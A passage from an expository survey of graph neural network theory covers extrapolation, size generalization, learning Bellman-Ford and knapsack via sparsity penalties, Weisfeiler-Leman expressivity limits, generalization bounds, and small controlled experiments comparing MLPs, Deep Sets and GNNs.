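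Four small graphs together meet this condition. A path of three nodes gives (2, 1, 2, 2), a path of four gives (2, 1, 4, 2), a star with three outer nodes gives (3, 1, 3, 3), and a triangle gives (2, 2, 6, 6). But no collection of regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree, can meet it, because each graph's highest and lowest degrees are equal, so the vectors span at most two dimensions.

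The experiments covered more than the proof. On the highest-degree task, the networks were trained on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes and tested on graphs of 50 to 100. On the shortest-path task, they were trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge weights from 1 to 5, and tested on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with, in some tests, weights of up to 10. Networks with the maximum or minimum built in extrapolated well and networks that used sums did not, although the choice mattered much less on data like the training data. Extrapolation also depended on the training graphs. On the highest-degree task, the networks did well if the highest and lowest degrees in training varied freely. On the shortest-path task, the error was larger when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

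A third experiment put the curve into the input. The network had to predict the motion of stars under gravity, which falls off with the square of the distance, so a message network that receives raw masses and positions has to learn a non-linear function. Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave it an extra feature for each pair of stars,

$$\frac{m_v\,(x_v - x_u)}{\lVert x_v - x_u \rVert^3}$$

which is the pull of star v on star u, up to a constant. This adds no information, since the network could compute it from the masses and positions, but the steps that remain are linear. The feature improved predictions when the central star weighed 200 kg instead of the 100 kg it had in training, and also when stars came closer together than they ever had in training. Xu, in *Graph Neural Networks*, a lecture on this line of work, adds multiplication as a further case. A network with built-in logarithms and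 exponentials only has to learn addition, because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y.

The theory does not give a proof for shortest paths. The second theorem is about an MLP trained alone, with correct labels for its own output, whereas a GNN's message network is trained together with the rest of the GNN. Distances and edge costs are also never negative, so the message network's inputs cannot cover every direction.

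### When larger graphs look different locally

Larger graphs may contain kinds of neighbourhood that never occur in small ones. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) describes these neighbourhoods using d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature. Its 1-pattern adds the list of its neighbours' features, its 2-pattern adds the neighbours' 1-patterns, and so on. After d rounds of message passing, a node's vector can depend only on its d-pattern. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern gives only the node's degree.

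In many families of graphs, these patterns change with size. Suppose every pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.3. In a 50-node graph, a node has about 15 neighbours on average and cannot have more than 49. In a 500-node graph, the average is about 150, and a node with 49 neighbours would be almost ten standard deviations below it. Almost every node in the larger graph therefore has a pattern that no 50-node graph can contain.

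A GNN trained to count edges could learn a rule that works on its training graphs but fails on others. The correct rule is to add up all the degrees and halve the total. If every node in the training graphs has degree 4, doubling the number of nodes also gives the right answer, and a GNN can represent either rule. On a graph with 100 nodes of degree 10, the correct rule gives 500 edges and the other gives 200.

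Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues prove that such solutions exist under very general conditions. If a GNN with d rounds can solve the task, and every test graph has at least one node whose d-pattern is absent from the training graphs, then some slightly deeper GNN is perfect on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. Roughly, this GNN is a correct network with an added detector that outputs zero on familiar patterns and a huge value on new ones. A second theorem covers patterns that are rare in the training graphs but common in the test graphs.

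These theorems show only that bad solutions exist, and any flexible enough model has bad solutions for inputs unlike its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches one of them. In the experiments, GNNs tended to converge to solutions that failed on large graphs when local patterns differed between graph sizes. Accuracy improved on several standard datasets when the network also learned to describe the local structure of large graphs, a task that didn't require their labels.

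A GNN can fit small graphs perfectly and still fail on larger ones. A proof that it works on larger graphs therefore has to rule out solutions that fit only the small ones, through the network's design, the choice of training graphs or a penalty on the weights.

### A training loss that guarantees Bellman-Ford

Nerem, Chen and colleagues use all three in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. Their GNN uses min aggregation on graphs with nonnegative edge weights. The source node starts at 0, and every other node starts at β, which stands for infinity and is larger than the sum of all the edge weights. The target is the result of K steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which is each node's shortest distance from the source along at most K edges.

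They begin with a network so small that one can solve for its parameters. For one step, it computes

$$h_u = \sigma\Big(w_2 \min_v\, \sigma\big(a\,d(v) + c\,\text{cost}(v,u) + b_1\big) + b_2\Big)$$

where σ is the ReLU and the five numbers a, c, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$ are trainable. Where both ReLUs are active, the network performs the Bellman-Ford update exactly if $w_2 a = 1$, $w_2 c = 1$ and $w_2 b_1 + b_2 = 0$. The training set consists of eight paths with one or two edges each. Because each ReLU is either active or not, the output on any of these paths follows one of only four linear formulas, and the eight paths are enough to pin down the right one.

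If the error at every node of these paths is below ε/20, then on any graph the output for a true distance x lies between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. With ε = 0.1, if every training error is below 0.005, the output for a true distance of 10 must lie between 8.9 and 11.1.

The main theorem allows MLPs of any width, with m layers each, and any number of rounds L that is at least K. Such a network has far more weights than it needs, and a low training error no longer rules out the bad solutions. The loss therefore includes a penalty of η for every parameter that is not zero:

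$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error on the training graphs} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of non-zero parameters})$$

The first step of the proof is to count the parameters needed for the Bellman-Ford algorithm. A graph neural network can carry out K steps perfectly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, which comes to ten for two rounds, two steps and two-layer MLPs.

The next step is to prove that no accurate network can have fewer non-zero parameters. To handle a single-edge path correctly, a signal has to pass through every layer of every MLP that updates a node, which requires at least mL non-zero parameters. To handle another training graph correctly, the messages in K of the rounds must depend on both the sender's distance and the edge weight, which requires another mK + K. The lowest possible loss is therefore η(mL + mK + K), which is the penalty when the error is zero.

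Each unnecessary parameter would add η to this minimum, so a network whose loss is within ε of it, with ε < η, has none. Each of its MLPs then has a single route from input to output, and the whole network reduces to K updates of single numbers:

$$h_u^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_v \big\{ h_v^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\,\text{cost}(v,u) \big\}$$

The rest of the training set consists of paths with K + 1 edges and various weights. The error on these paths stays small only if $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ are close to values that reproduce Bellman-Ford, possibly with a rescaling in one round that later rounds undo.

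Under the theorem, the computed K-step distances are correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε on graphs of any size and shape, where M is the number of training-graph nodes reachable from the source. The theorem also requires η to be below 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)). If M were 50 and the algorithm needed ten parameters, η would have to be below 0.001, and computing distances to within 1% would require a loss within 0.0002 of the minimum.

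The minimum is known in advance, so anyone can check whether a trained network meets the condition. Ordinary test scores don't provide a comparable check, because they cover only the kinds of graph in the test set.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of non-zero parameters, because the count changes in jumps, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values, a common substitute. They trained a two-round network with 64 hidden units per MLP on two steps of Bellman-Ford, using the theorem's training set and eight more paths that made training easier. The 200 test graphs included cycles of three and four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and random graphs in which half of all pairs of nodes have an edge. The test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it, and the network trained with the penalty met the theorem's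 condition.

They also tested both networks on sparser random graphs, with an average degree of 5. In some of these tests, they ran the two-step network three times in a row to compute six steps.

| Test error | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Two steps, with penalty | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |
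| Six steps, with penalty | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |

Even without the penalty, the error over two steps is about 2% at every size, so adding nodes alone barely raises it. One reason is that in a graph with an average degree of 5, a source reaches only about 30 nodes in two steps, whether the graph has 100 nodes or 1,000. The penalty matters much more on the first test set, which has many dense graphs, and when the network runs repeatedly. Over six steps on 1,000 nodes, the error is about 23 times as large without the penalty.

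### A finite training set for graphs of every size

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues extend the approach to other algorithms in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* Their general argument depends on two properties. A function is Lipschitz with constant c if moving its input by any distance r changes its output by at most cr. A set of inputs is a cover of radius r if every possible input is within r of one in the set.

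Suppose that the training set is such a cover. For any new input x, let $x_i$ be the nearest training example, f the learned function and g the true one. Then

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - g(x_i)| + |g(x_i) - g(x)|$$

The middle term is the error on a training example, and the other two are small if both functions are Lipschitz. If both Lipschitz constants are 2, the radius is 0.02, and every training error is at most 0.02, then the total error cannot exceed 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.1. Because the training loss is an average over N examples, it has to be below 0.02/N to guarantee that each one has an error of at most 0.02.

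A penalty limits the learned function's Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is hard to compute, so the penalty uses an upper bound calculated from the weights, such as the product of the weight matrices' norms in a plain MLP.

A finite set can cover graphs of every size for some kinds of aggregation, because K rounds of message passing bring in information from at most K edges away and the aggregation discards the number of neighbours. Under mean aggregation, a node with 1,000 neighbours, half with the value 0.2 and half with 0.8, is equivalent to a node with one neighbour of each kind. Minimum and maximum aggregation also discard the proportions. Wittig and colleagues prove that a finite cover exists for mean, minimum and maximum aggregation, and for a sum divided by a normalising factor. No finite cover exists for an ordinary sum when the degree is unlimited.

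Bellman-Ford with a fixed number of steps fits the framework directly, since a GNN with min aggregation can represent it exactly. Many other dynamic programs also fit once rewritten as shortest-path problems. The paper's example is the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to pack the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

The rewritten problem has a node (i, j) for every situation in which the first i items have been considered and the packed weight is j. An edge of length 0 represents leaving out the next item. An edge whose length is minus the item's value represents packing it, and leads to a node with a larger j. Edges of length 0 connect all the final situations to an end node.

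If the capacity is 5 and the three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and values 3, 4 and 5, the best choice is to pack the first two. This choice corresponds to the path (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 5) and then the end node, with a length of −3 − 4 + 0 + 0 = −7. No path is shorter, so the greatest value is 7.

The graph for this small instance has 25 nodes, and it grows with the capacity. The number of rounds depends only on the number of items, so the guarantee covers any capacity but only a limited number of items.

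Another example in the paper, PageRank, is weaker than it looks because the scores never change. PageRank scores a node by the scores of the nodes that link to it. Wittig and colleagues compute each new score as 1 − ξ plus ξ times the weighted average of the neighbours' scores, for a constant ξ below 1. All scores start at 1, so every average is 1 and the scores stay at 1. The usual form of PageRank takes a sum instead of an average, with each neighbour's score divided by that neighbour's own total edge weight. A hub's score can then grow with the number of its neighbours, so the result for mean aggregation does not cover this form.

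For Bellman-Ford, the paper improves on the result of Nerem and colleagues. K + 1 training graphs, all paths, are enough for K steps, and the penalty is a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can work with directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, for any ε below ½, the error on a K-step distance x is at most ε(x + 1) on any graph. For a distance of 9 and ε = 0.05, the error is at most 0.5. But the network must have exactly K rounds, and each message must be a single number. The edge weights in the training graphs and the strength of the penalty also grow exponentially with K, though the paper outlines ways around this.

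The experiments used networks with two or three rounds and test graphs with 64 to 1,024 nodes. With the new penalty, the test error stayed between 0.0032 and 0.0033 at every size. An ordinary penalty on absolute values gave errors of 0.0053 to 0.0061. With a penalty on squares, errors averaged between 0.013 and 0.037 and varied widely between training runs. Graphs whose average degree grew with their size were no harder than graphs with a constant average degree, as one would hope with min aggregation. By contrast, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues found failures when local structure changed with size.

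Wittig and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Outside the Bellman-Ford case, they prove that a suitable training set exists but give no practical way to construct it. Computing a cover of a space of graphs can take a great deal of computation, and a random sample of graphs may not be a cover. Their analysis applies only to polynomial-time algorithms. They support the claim that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss only with experiments using two or three rounds, not with a proof.

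### Exact execution

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, by Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, gives a proof that does include the training step. It uses the NTK regime, where the outcome of training the MLPs on the algorithm's instructions is known.

Each node stores a string of bits, some private and some for messages. The designer divides the string into blocks, and each instruction specifies what to output when one block contains a particular pattern. Many MLPs learn the same instructions from different random starting weights. A GNN then uses the average of their outputs as its update rule, and a threshold turns every entry of the average into exactly 0 or 1. Each node sends its message bits to its neighbours, where each sender has its own slot, so adding up the messages doesn't mix them.

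The threshold keeps small errors from building up, because any output on its correct side becomes exactly correct before the next round begins. In the theorem of Xu, Li and colleagues, by contrast, an error of ε could grow to 127ε over seven modules.

The result covers every algorithm in the LOCAL model, a standard model of distributed computing in which each node is a processor that exchanges messages with its neighbours in rounds. It requires each node to have degree at most D and limited memory. Separate theorems give concrete instruction sets for message flooding (passing a message on until it reaches every node), breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford.

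Flooding works on graphs of any size. The other three need a unique number for each node, so with l bits they can handle at most $2^l - 1$ nodes. For Bellman-Ford, the training set grows in proportion to lD², so going from 16 to 32 bits would double the training data while raising the limit from 65,535 nodes to about 4.3 billion.

This requires a great deal of computation. The theoretical number of MLPs grows as the fourth power of D for flooding and Bellman-Ford, so allowing twice as many neighbours takes about 16 times as many MLPs. The bound on the number of rounds for Bellman-Ford grows faster than the square of the number of nodes, because each round performs only small bit operations and information has to travel across the graph.

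Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues had the computing resources to run the full method only on flooding. They calculated that guaranteeing correct execution can take thousands of MLPs even when D or the message length is below ten. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy reached 100% as they added MLPs, and this took far fewer MLPs than they had calculated. In another test, on complete graphs of 3 to 15 nodes, they replaced the MLPs with the exact infinite-width prediction. The full design worked on every size, but accuracy fell as the graphs grew in versions without the threshold or without the special encoding of the blocks.

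### How much of the algorithm the designer supplies

In each of these results, the network starts out with a large part of the algorithm. For shortest paths, the designer chooses the minimum as the aggregation, marks the source, sets the starting values and fixes the number of rounds. In the five-parameter network of Nerem and colleagues, training only has to satisfy three equations, which together mean that distance and edge cost each count once and nothing else is added. In the full-sized network, training also has to eliminate the weights that the algorithm does not use, and the difference between test errors of 0.288 and 0.006 shows that this is difficult.

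Marking the source is as important as taking the minimum. Wittig and colleagues prove that message passing cannot compute these distances without the mark. In their experiments, where lower scores are better, a standard network scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while a network that could single out a node scored between 0.003 and 0.004.

For the knapsack problem, the designer contributes even more. The nodes of the rewritten graph are the subproblems of the textbook dynamic program, and its edges are the possible decisions. Working out those subproblems is most of the difficulty in designing the algorithm, and the GNN only has to perform the same addition and minimum as in any shortest-path problem. The theorem does not apply to a GNN that receives only the list of items. In the exact-execution result, the MLPs learn only to combine the designer's instructions correctly in situations that were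 not in their training data.

No fixed number of rounds is enough for all graphs. A shortest route through n nodes can have n − 1 edges, so a network with K rounds can give the wrong distance when the shortest route has more than K edges, even if it executes every step perfectly. Running the trained network repeatedly removes this limit, and the six-step results suggest that a network with the penalty can remain accurate when run this way. But someone still has to choose the number of runs, whereas the ordinary Bellman-Ford algorithm can stop as soon as a round changes nothing.

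## What message passing cannot do, and what general error bounds say

The shortest-path guarantees need a marked source because message passing has a limit that no weights or training data can remove. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles have the same number of nodes, and every node has two neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same vector, they all receive the same two messages and make the same update, so their vectors remain identical after every round. The GNN must therefore give both graphs the same output, even though they differ in whether they are connected, how many triangles they contain and how long their shortest cycle is.

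Marking one node lets message passing tell the two graphs apart, because the network can search outward from that node by passing the mark from neighbor to neighbor. After one step, three nodes are marked in both graphs, counting the original. In the ring, five are marked after two steps and all six after three, while in the triangles the count stays at three. A final sum then counts six marked nodes in the ring and three in the triangles.

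### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

The general form of this limit comes from a test that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that represent their features. At each step, two nodes get the same new colour only if they had the same old colour and their neighbours' colours match, counting repeats. The graphs differ if some colour occurs more often in one than in the other. In the ring and the triangles, all nodes share one colour at every step, whereas a path of six nodes gets a second colour at the first step because its two ends have only one neighbour each.

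Jegelka explains that if a GNN gives two graphs different outputs, the test also tells them apart. A GNN can match the test if its aggregation never gives two different collections of neighbours the same result. A sum can do this, but a mean or minimum cannot, because it discards the number of neighbours.

The test separates any two trees with different structures, and it separates large random graphs with probability approaching one. It cannot separate regular graphs of the same size and degree, such as the ring and the triangles. Jegelka lists several properties that ordinary message passing therefore cannot decide, including the length of the shortest or longest cycle, the diameter and the total number of cycles. Ordinary message passing also cannot count copies of a connected pattern of three or more nodes, unless the pattern is a star.

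None of this restricts the furthest-pair task, where the graph is complete and all the information is in the treasures' features, so two different sets of treasures start with different colours. The limit affects tasks in which the nodes look alike and the answer depends on the pattern of edges.

### Shortest paths and spanning trees

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig and colleagues adapt the example of the ring and the triangles to prove that an unmarked GNN cannot compute every shortest-path length. Each triangle has sides of length 1, 1 and 3, and an edge of length 5 joins the two corners where the short sides meet. A GNN cannot distinguish the other four corners. The shortest path from one of these four to another has length 2 if both are in the same triangle and 7 if they are in different triangles. An unmarked GNN gives the same output for both destinations,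 so it must be wrong by at least 2.5 for one of them.

The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all nodes. For this problem, the second graph is a ring with sides 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, plus a chord of length 5 that joins the two nodes where short sides meet. The tree's total length is 9 in the joined triangles and 7 in the ring, but the GNN gives the same output for both.

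Marking one node is enough for shortest paths from that node, but not for spanning trees. Wittig and colleagues construct two graphs of 14 nodes with tree costs of 39 and 31 that a GNN cannot separate even with a marked node. Marking every node in turn and combining the results does work. Their proof expresses the cost through the number of connected pieces:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_j (\kappa_j - \kappa_{j+1})\, w_j$$

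Here $w_1 < w_2 < \dots$ are the different edge lengths, and $\kappa_j$ is the number of pieces that remain if one keeps only edges shorter than $w_j$. The final κ counts the pieces of the whole graph. In both six-node graphs, the edges of length 1 reduce six pieces to two. In the ring, an edge of length 3 then joins these two pieces, for a total of 4 × 1 + 3 = 7. In the triangles, only the edge of length 5 can join the two pieces, for a total of 4 × 1 + 5 = 9. The totals differ because the edges shorter than 5 form one ring in one graph and two triangles in the other, which unmarked message passing cannot distinguish.

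The experiments agree with the proof. The test score averages |h − x|/(x + 1) over nodes, where h is the network's output and x is the true distance after two steps of Bellman-Ford. On random graphs of 64 nodes, the network scored 0.97 without a marked source and 0.0035 with one. A score of 0.97 is about as bad as outputting zero everywhere, which would score 0.98 at a node with a true distance of 50. The unmarked network also failed to fit the training graphs, as one would expect if the problem is expressivity and not a lack of examples. Its training loss stayed at 28.5, against 2.1 for the marked network.

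### Depth, width and bottlenecks

Suppose every node has its own identifier. Jegelka reports that a GNN can then compute anything a computer can on connected graphs, given sufficiently powerful update functions, vectors of unlimited width and at least as many rounds as the graph's diameter. With limited width and depth, other barriers appear. Loukas derived them in 2020 from a model of distributed computing that limits the length of messages. For a GNN with T rounds and vectors of width w on n nodes, the bounds have the form

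$$T w \ge c\,\frac{n}{\log n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T\sqrt{w} \ge c'\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\log n}$$

for some constants c and c′. The first applies to detecting cycles and computing the diameter, and the second to shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and minimum cuts. If n grows from 1,000 to a million while the number of rounds stays fixed, the minimum width grows 500-fold under the first bound and 250-fold under the second. These are worst-case bounds, so particular families of graphs can be much easier. Bellman-Ford manages with one number per node because it may take as many as n − 1 rounds.

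A related problem is over-squashing, in which signals from many distant nodes must fit into one vector of fixed width. In a binary tree, ten rounds bring information from 1,024 leaves to the root, and all of it passes through the vectors of the root's two children. Jegelka describes a bound on such bottlenecks for networks without a shared global memory. The number of symbols that can pass between two groups of nodes is at most the number of edges between them, times the width, times the number of rounds. If a single edge joins two groups of 1,000 nodes, at most 640 symbols can cross it in ten rounds at width 64, fewer than one per node.

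How much this matters depends on what has to cross the bottleneck. For shortest paths from one source, a node needs only the best distance so far, which it can find by taking the minimum over any number of routes. Matching each item in one group with its partner in the other requires many separate facts to cross, and no such summary exists. In the furthest-pair task, every two treasures share an edge, so no message has to travel through a third treasure, but the number of messages grows as n².

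Every remedy for these limits costs something, in computation or in the guarantees that made GNNs attractive.

| Remedy | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mark one node | Shortest paths from that node | The task must supply the node |
| Mark each node in turn | The cost of a minimum spanning tree | n runs of the network |
| Random node identifiers | Approximating any function on graphs of a given size, with high probability, if there is also a global readout | The output is random, and invariance is only approximate |
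| A vector for every pair of nodes | Separating the ring from the triangles | n² vectors, with about n³ steps per round |
| Recursion over neighbourhoods, k levels deep | Counting patterns of limited size | Up to about nᵏ steps |
| An edge between every two nodes | Direct messages across bottlenecks | n² messages per round |

Using a vector for each pair of nodes works on the running example because the network updates each pair by checking it against all the other nodes, and adjacent nodes share a neighbour in a triangle but not in the ring. With 1,000 nodes, however, the network has to store a million vectors and make about a billion of these checks in each round.

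### Representable, but outside the guarantee

Some functions are easy for a GNN to represent but are not covered by Wittig and colleagues' learning guarantee for graphs of every size. The simplest is a node's degree. A GNN computes it exactly in one round if every neighbour sends the number 1 and the node sums the messages.

Their guarantee requires a finite cover of all possible graphs, under a distance measure for which the target is Lipschitz. Suppose moving one unit of distance can change the degree by at most one. In complete graphs with 1, 2, 3 and more nodes, the degrees are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so these graphs are all at least one unit apart. A training graph can then be within 0.4 of at most one of them, so a finite training set leaves infinitely many uncovered. Rescaling the distance does not help. Wittig and colleagues point out that the same obstacle arises for any GNN as powerful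 as the Weisfeiler-Leman test, because the first step of the test already records the degree.

This shows that a sufficient condition for learning fails, but it does not prove that degree is unlearnable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that a GNN trained in the NTK regime on suitable small graphs learns the highest degree in graphs of any size. The covering argument fails for that function in the same way, because every node in a complete graph has the highest degree, but the network still learns the function.

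### Error bounds that ignore the task

Another kind of theory, which applies to any task, bounds the gap between a GNN's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. If such a bound were smaller for GNNs than for MLPs or RNNs on relational tasks, it could explain their advantage without algorithmic alignment. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) review this theory in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, as do Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026) in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*.

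The oldest bounds use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, D. This is the largest number of inputs for which a class of networks can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. With N training examples, every network in the class satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eN/D)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

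The last term allows for an unlucky draw of training examples and is only 0.005 for 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The middle term reflects how flexible the class is, and bringing it below 0.1 takes about 1,700 examples per unit of D.

Morris and colleagues calculated D for GNNs in 2023. For wide enough networks and graphs of up to n nodes with binary features, D equals the number of graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can tell apart in as many steps as the GNN has rounds. The ring and the triangles count as one graph, but the test separates all 823,065 different trees with 20 nodes. With enough rounds, D is therefore at least 823,065 for graphs of up to 20 nodes, and the bound would require about 1.4 billion training graphs. More expressive GNNs separate more graphs, so their D is even larger.

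Limiting the size of the network gives other bounds. For GNNs with sigmoid activations, p parameters and H hidden units, Jegelka gives a VC dimension bound of order p²H²n². The bound for RNNs is the same, and the bound for MLPs with the same p and H is smaller by a factor of n². But an MLP that imitates one round of message passing by copying the pair function for all n² pairs has n² times as many parameters and hidden units, so its bound is n⁶ times the GNN's, or a million times for ten objects. Since all of these are upper bounds, neither comparison establishes which network needs fewer examples.

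Franks and colleagues refine this result by replacing network size with the margin, the separation between the two classes after the GNN has turned each graph into a vector. If the vectors lie in a ball of radius r and the classes are at least 2λ apart, the VC dimension is of order r²/λ². With r = 10 and λ = 1 that is about 100, and doubling the margin cuts it to about 25. A more expressive GNN can therefore generalise better if the added expressiveness moves the classes further apart, although simply counting the graphs it can separate suggests the opposite.

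### Bounds that use the data or the trained weights

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. Garg and colleagues bounded it for GNNs in 2020, and Ayday and colleagues give the bound in the simplified form

$$\frac{w L b}{\sqrt{N}}$$

up to a constant, where w is the width, L the number of rounds and b the highest degree. For a width of 64, three rounds, a degree of 4 and 60,000 graphs, the value is about 3.1. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, this guarantees nothing. Ayday and colleagues conclude that N must be much larger than wL, but the formula requires N to be much larger than the square of wLb. Reducing the value to 0.1 in this example would take about 59 million graphs.

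Jegelka notes that the corresponding bound for an RNN is the same with a branching factor of 1, because a sequence is a tree that never branches. The bound is therefore lower for an RNN than for a GNN of equal width and depth. On the 25 treasures, a GNN needs one round at degree 24 and an RNN takes 25 steps, so the factor Lb is 24 for the GNN and 25 for the RNN. The formula barely distinguishes them, although the GNN compares every pair directly and the RNN has to rely on its memory.

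PAC-Bayesian bounds add random noise to the trained weights and measure how far the resulting distribution is from one fixed before training. They are tighter when the noise barely changes the output. According to Vasileiou and colleagues, the bound of Liao and colleagues grows with width h as $\sqrt{h \log h}$, while the Rademacher bound grows as $h\sqrt{\log h}$. At a width of 64, these factors are about 16 and 130. Liao and colleagues' bound still grows as a power of the highest degree, and the exponent increases with every round. For graph convolutional networks (GCNs), simple GNNs that take a weighted sum of neighbours' vectors and apply one weight matrix, the bound generalises an earlier one for MLPs. The degree factor can only make it larger, so this family, too, gives the GNN no tighter a bound than an MLP with equal weights.

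Stability bounds depend on how much the trained network changes if one training example is removed. Verma and Zhang proved one in 2019 for one-layer GCNs that classify nodes. It contains the factor $\lambda^{2T}$, where T is now the number of training steps and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that combines neighbours' vectors. In both the ring and the triangles, adding a node's own vector to those of its two neighbours gives λ = 3, so the factor is about 10⁹⁵ after 100 steps. Averaging the three vectors gives λ = 1, so the factor stays at 1.

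Covering-number bounds depend on how many small regions are needed to cover the space of input graphs. Two graphs count as close if message passing treats them similarly, so the ring and the triangles, which it cannot tell apart, are at distance zero. These bounds could favour a GNN over an MLP, but only because a GNN ignores the order of its inputs, which Deep Sets also does.

Vasileiou and colleagues call bounds based on the capacity of a whole class inherently pessimistic, because they hold for any method of choosing a network from the class, including the worst. Ayday and colleagues add that the bounds are not tight and may not reflect how trained GNNs perform. A more basic problem for explaining relational reasoning is that the function to be learned affects these bounds only indirectly, through the margin or the size of the trained weights. It does not affect the plain VC bound at all,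 so a GNN has the same VC bound whether the labels depend on the furthest pair or are random. Algorithmic alignment, despite its assumptions, does give different values for different tasks.

### Random graphs with known communities

Bounds for random-graph models do specify the task. In the contextual stochastic block model, each of n nodes belongs to one of two communities, and the goal is to recover each node's community. A node's feature vector is μ or −μ, depending on its community, plus Gaussian noise. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same community and with a smaller probability q otherwise.

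Averaging over neighbours reduces the noise in node features. With n = 10,000, p = 0.04 and q = 0.01, a node has about 250 neighbours, 200 of them from its own community. The average of their features keeps 60% of the signal, while its noise is about 16 times smaller. Ayday and colleagues present a theorem that a one-layer GCN recovers every label if the length of μ is well above $\log n/\sqrt{n(p+q)}$. A linear classifier that uses only the features succeeds if that length is above $\sqrt{\log n}$, and can fail if it stays bounded as n grows. Ignoring constants, the two thresholds here are about 0.4 and 3.

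This result implies that a graph network outperforms an MLP that uses only each node's own features, because a linear rule is already optimal for those features. But only the GCN receives the edges, so it has more information. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Ayday and colleagues report that statistical guarantees for trained GNNs in such models cover only GCNs with linear activations.

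## Controlled experiments with feed-forward, recurrent and graph networks

Unlike the general error bounds, algorithmic alignment predicts that a given network will learn some relational tasks from far fewer examples than others. Xu and colleagues tested this on four small tasks of increasing complexity. They trained MLPs, Deep Sets and GNNs, and chose the settings that did best on validation data. They then measured accuracy on new examples of the same size, so the experiments test generalisation but not extrapolation.

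### Treasures and monsters

The simplest task uses sets of 25 treasures like those in the furthest-pair puzzle, but the answer is just the difference between the highest and lowest values. With 50,000 training examples, Deep Sets gave the exact answer for 96% of the test sets and the MLP for 9%. The MLP had fitted its training data perfectly, but on new data it did no better than a program that always answers 97, the most common difference for 25 random whole numbers from 0 to 100. That program would also be right about 9% of the time.

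When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value before passing them to the MLP, its accuracy rose to 100%. After sorting, the answer is the last value minus the first. Sorting the input therefore helped the MLP as much as switching to Deep Sets would have. But finding the largest and smallest values is the hard part of this task, and sorting does it before training begins. Sorting also requires someone to know that value is the right property to sort by.

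On the furthest-pair task, GNNs scored above 90% and Deep Sets 21%. Always guessing the same pair of different colours would be right about 5.6% of the time, so Deep Sets had learned something, perhaps that treasures near the corners of the grid are more likely to belong to the furthest pair. Sorting would not help much. If the treasures lay on a line, sorting by position would put the furthest pair first and last, but no simple ordering does this in eight dimensions.

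Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of Deep Sets to the fact that a distance is not a sum of single-object terms. That alone doesn't settle the matter, because the greatest distance in a set can be computed without comparing any pairs. With two coordinates, x and y, the distance between two treasures is

$$|\Delta x| + |\Delta y| = \max\big(|\Delta(x+y)|,\; |\Delta(x-y)|\big)$$

so the greatest distance in the set is either the range of x + y or the range of x − y, whichever is larger. Deep Sets can learn ranges, as the first task showed. With eight coordinates, however, there are 128 ranges, and the second network would have to compare them all while keeping track of the colours. That is a long loop for one module to learn, so the low score is still consistent with alignment.

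The third task is a game that amounts to finding a shortest path. A trainer starts at level 0 on a grid with ten monsters, whose levels run from 1 to 10, and has to defeat a particular monster. The trainer can challenge any monster of a higher level, which means moving to its position and taking on its level. Each move adds the distance travelled times the difference in level to a total, which the trainer has to keep as low as possible. If the trainer is at (0, 0) and the target is a level-4 monster at (6, 2), going there directly gives a total of 8 × 4 = 32. Stopping first at a level-2 monster at (3, 1) reduces the total to 4 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 16.

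The training labels give only the lowest total cost, so the networks also have to learn what a single move costs. With 200,000 training games, GNNs reached 94% with four rounds of message passing and 95% with seven. GNNs with fewer than four rounds, Deep Sets and MLPs did not generalise well. The comparison between GNNs of different depths is one of the best controlled in the paper, because the input, the graph and the type of module stay the same. Extra rounds add weights, but the much larger MLPs and Deep Sets models did worse.

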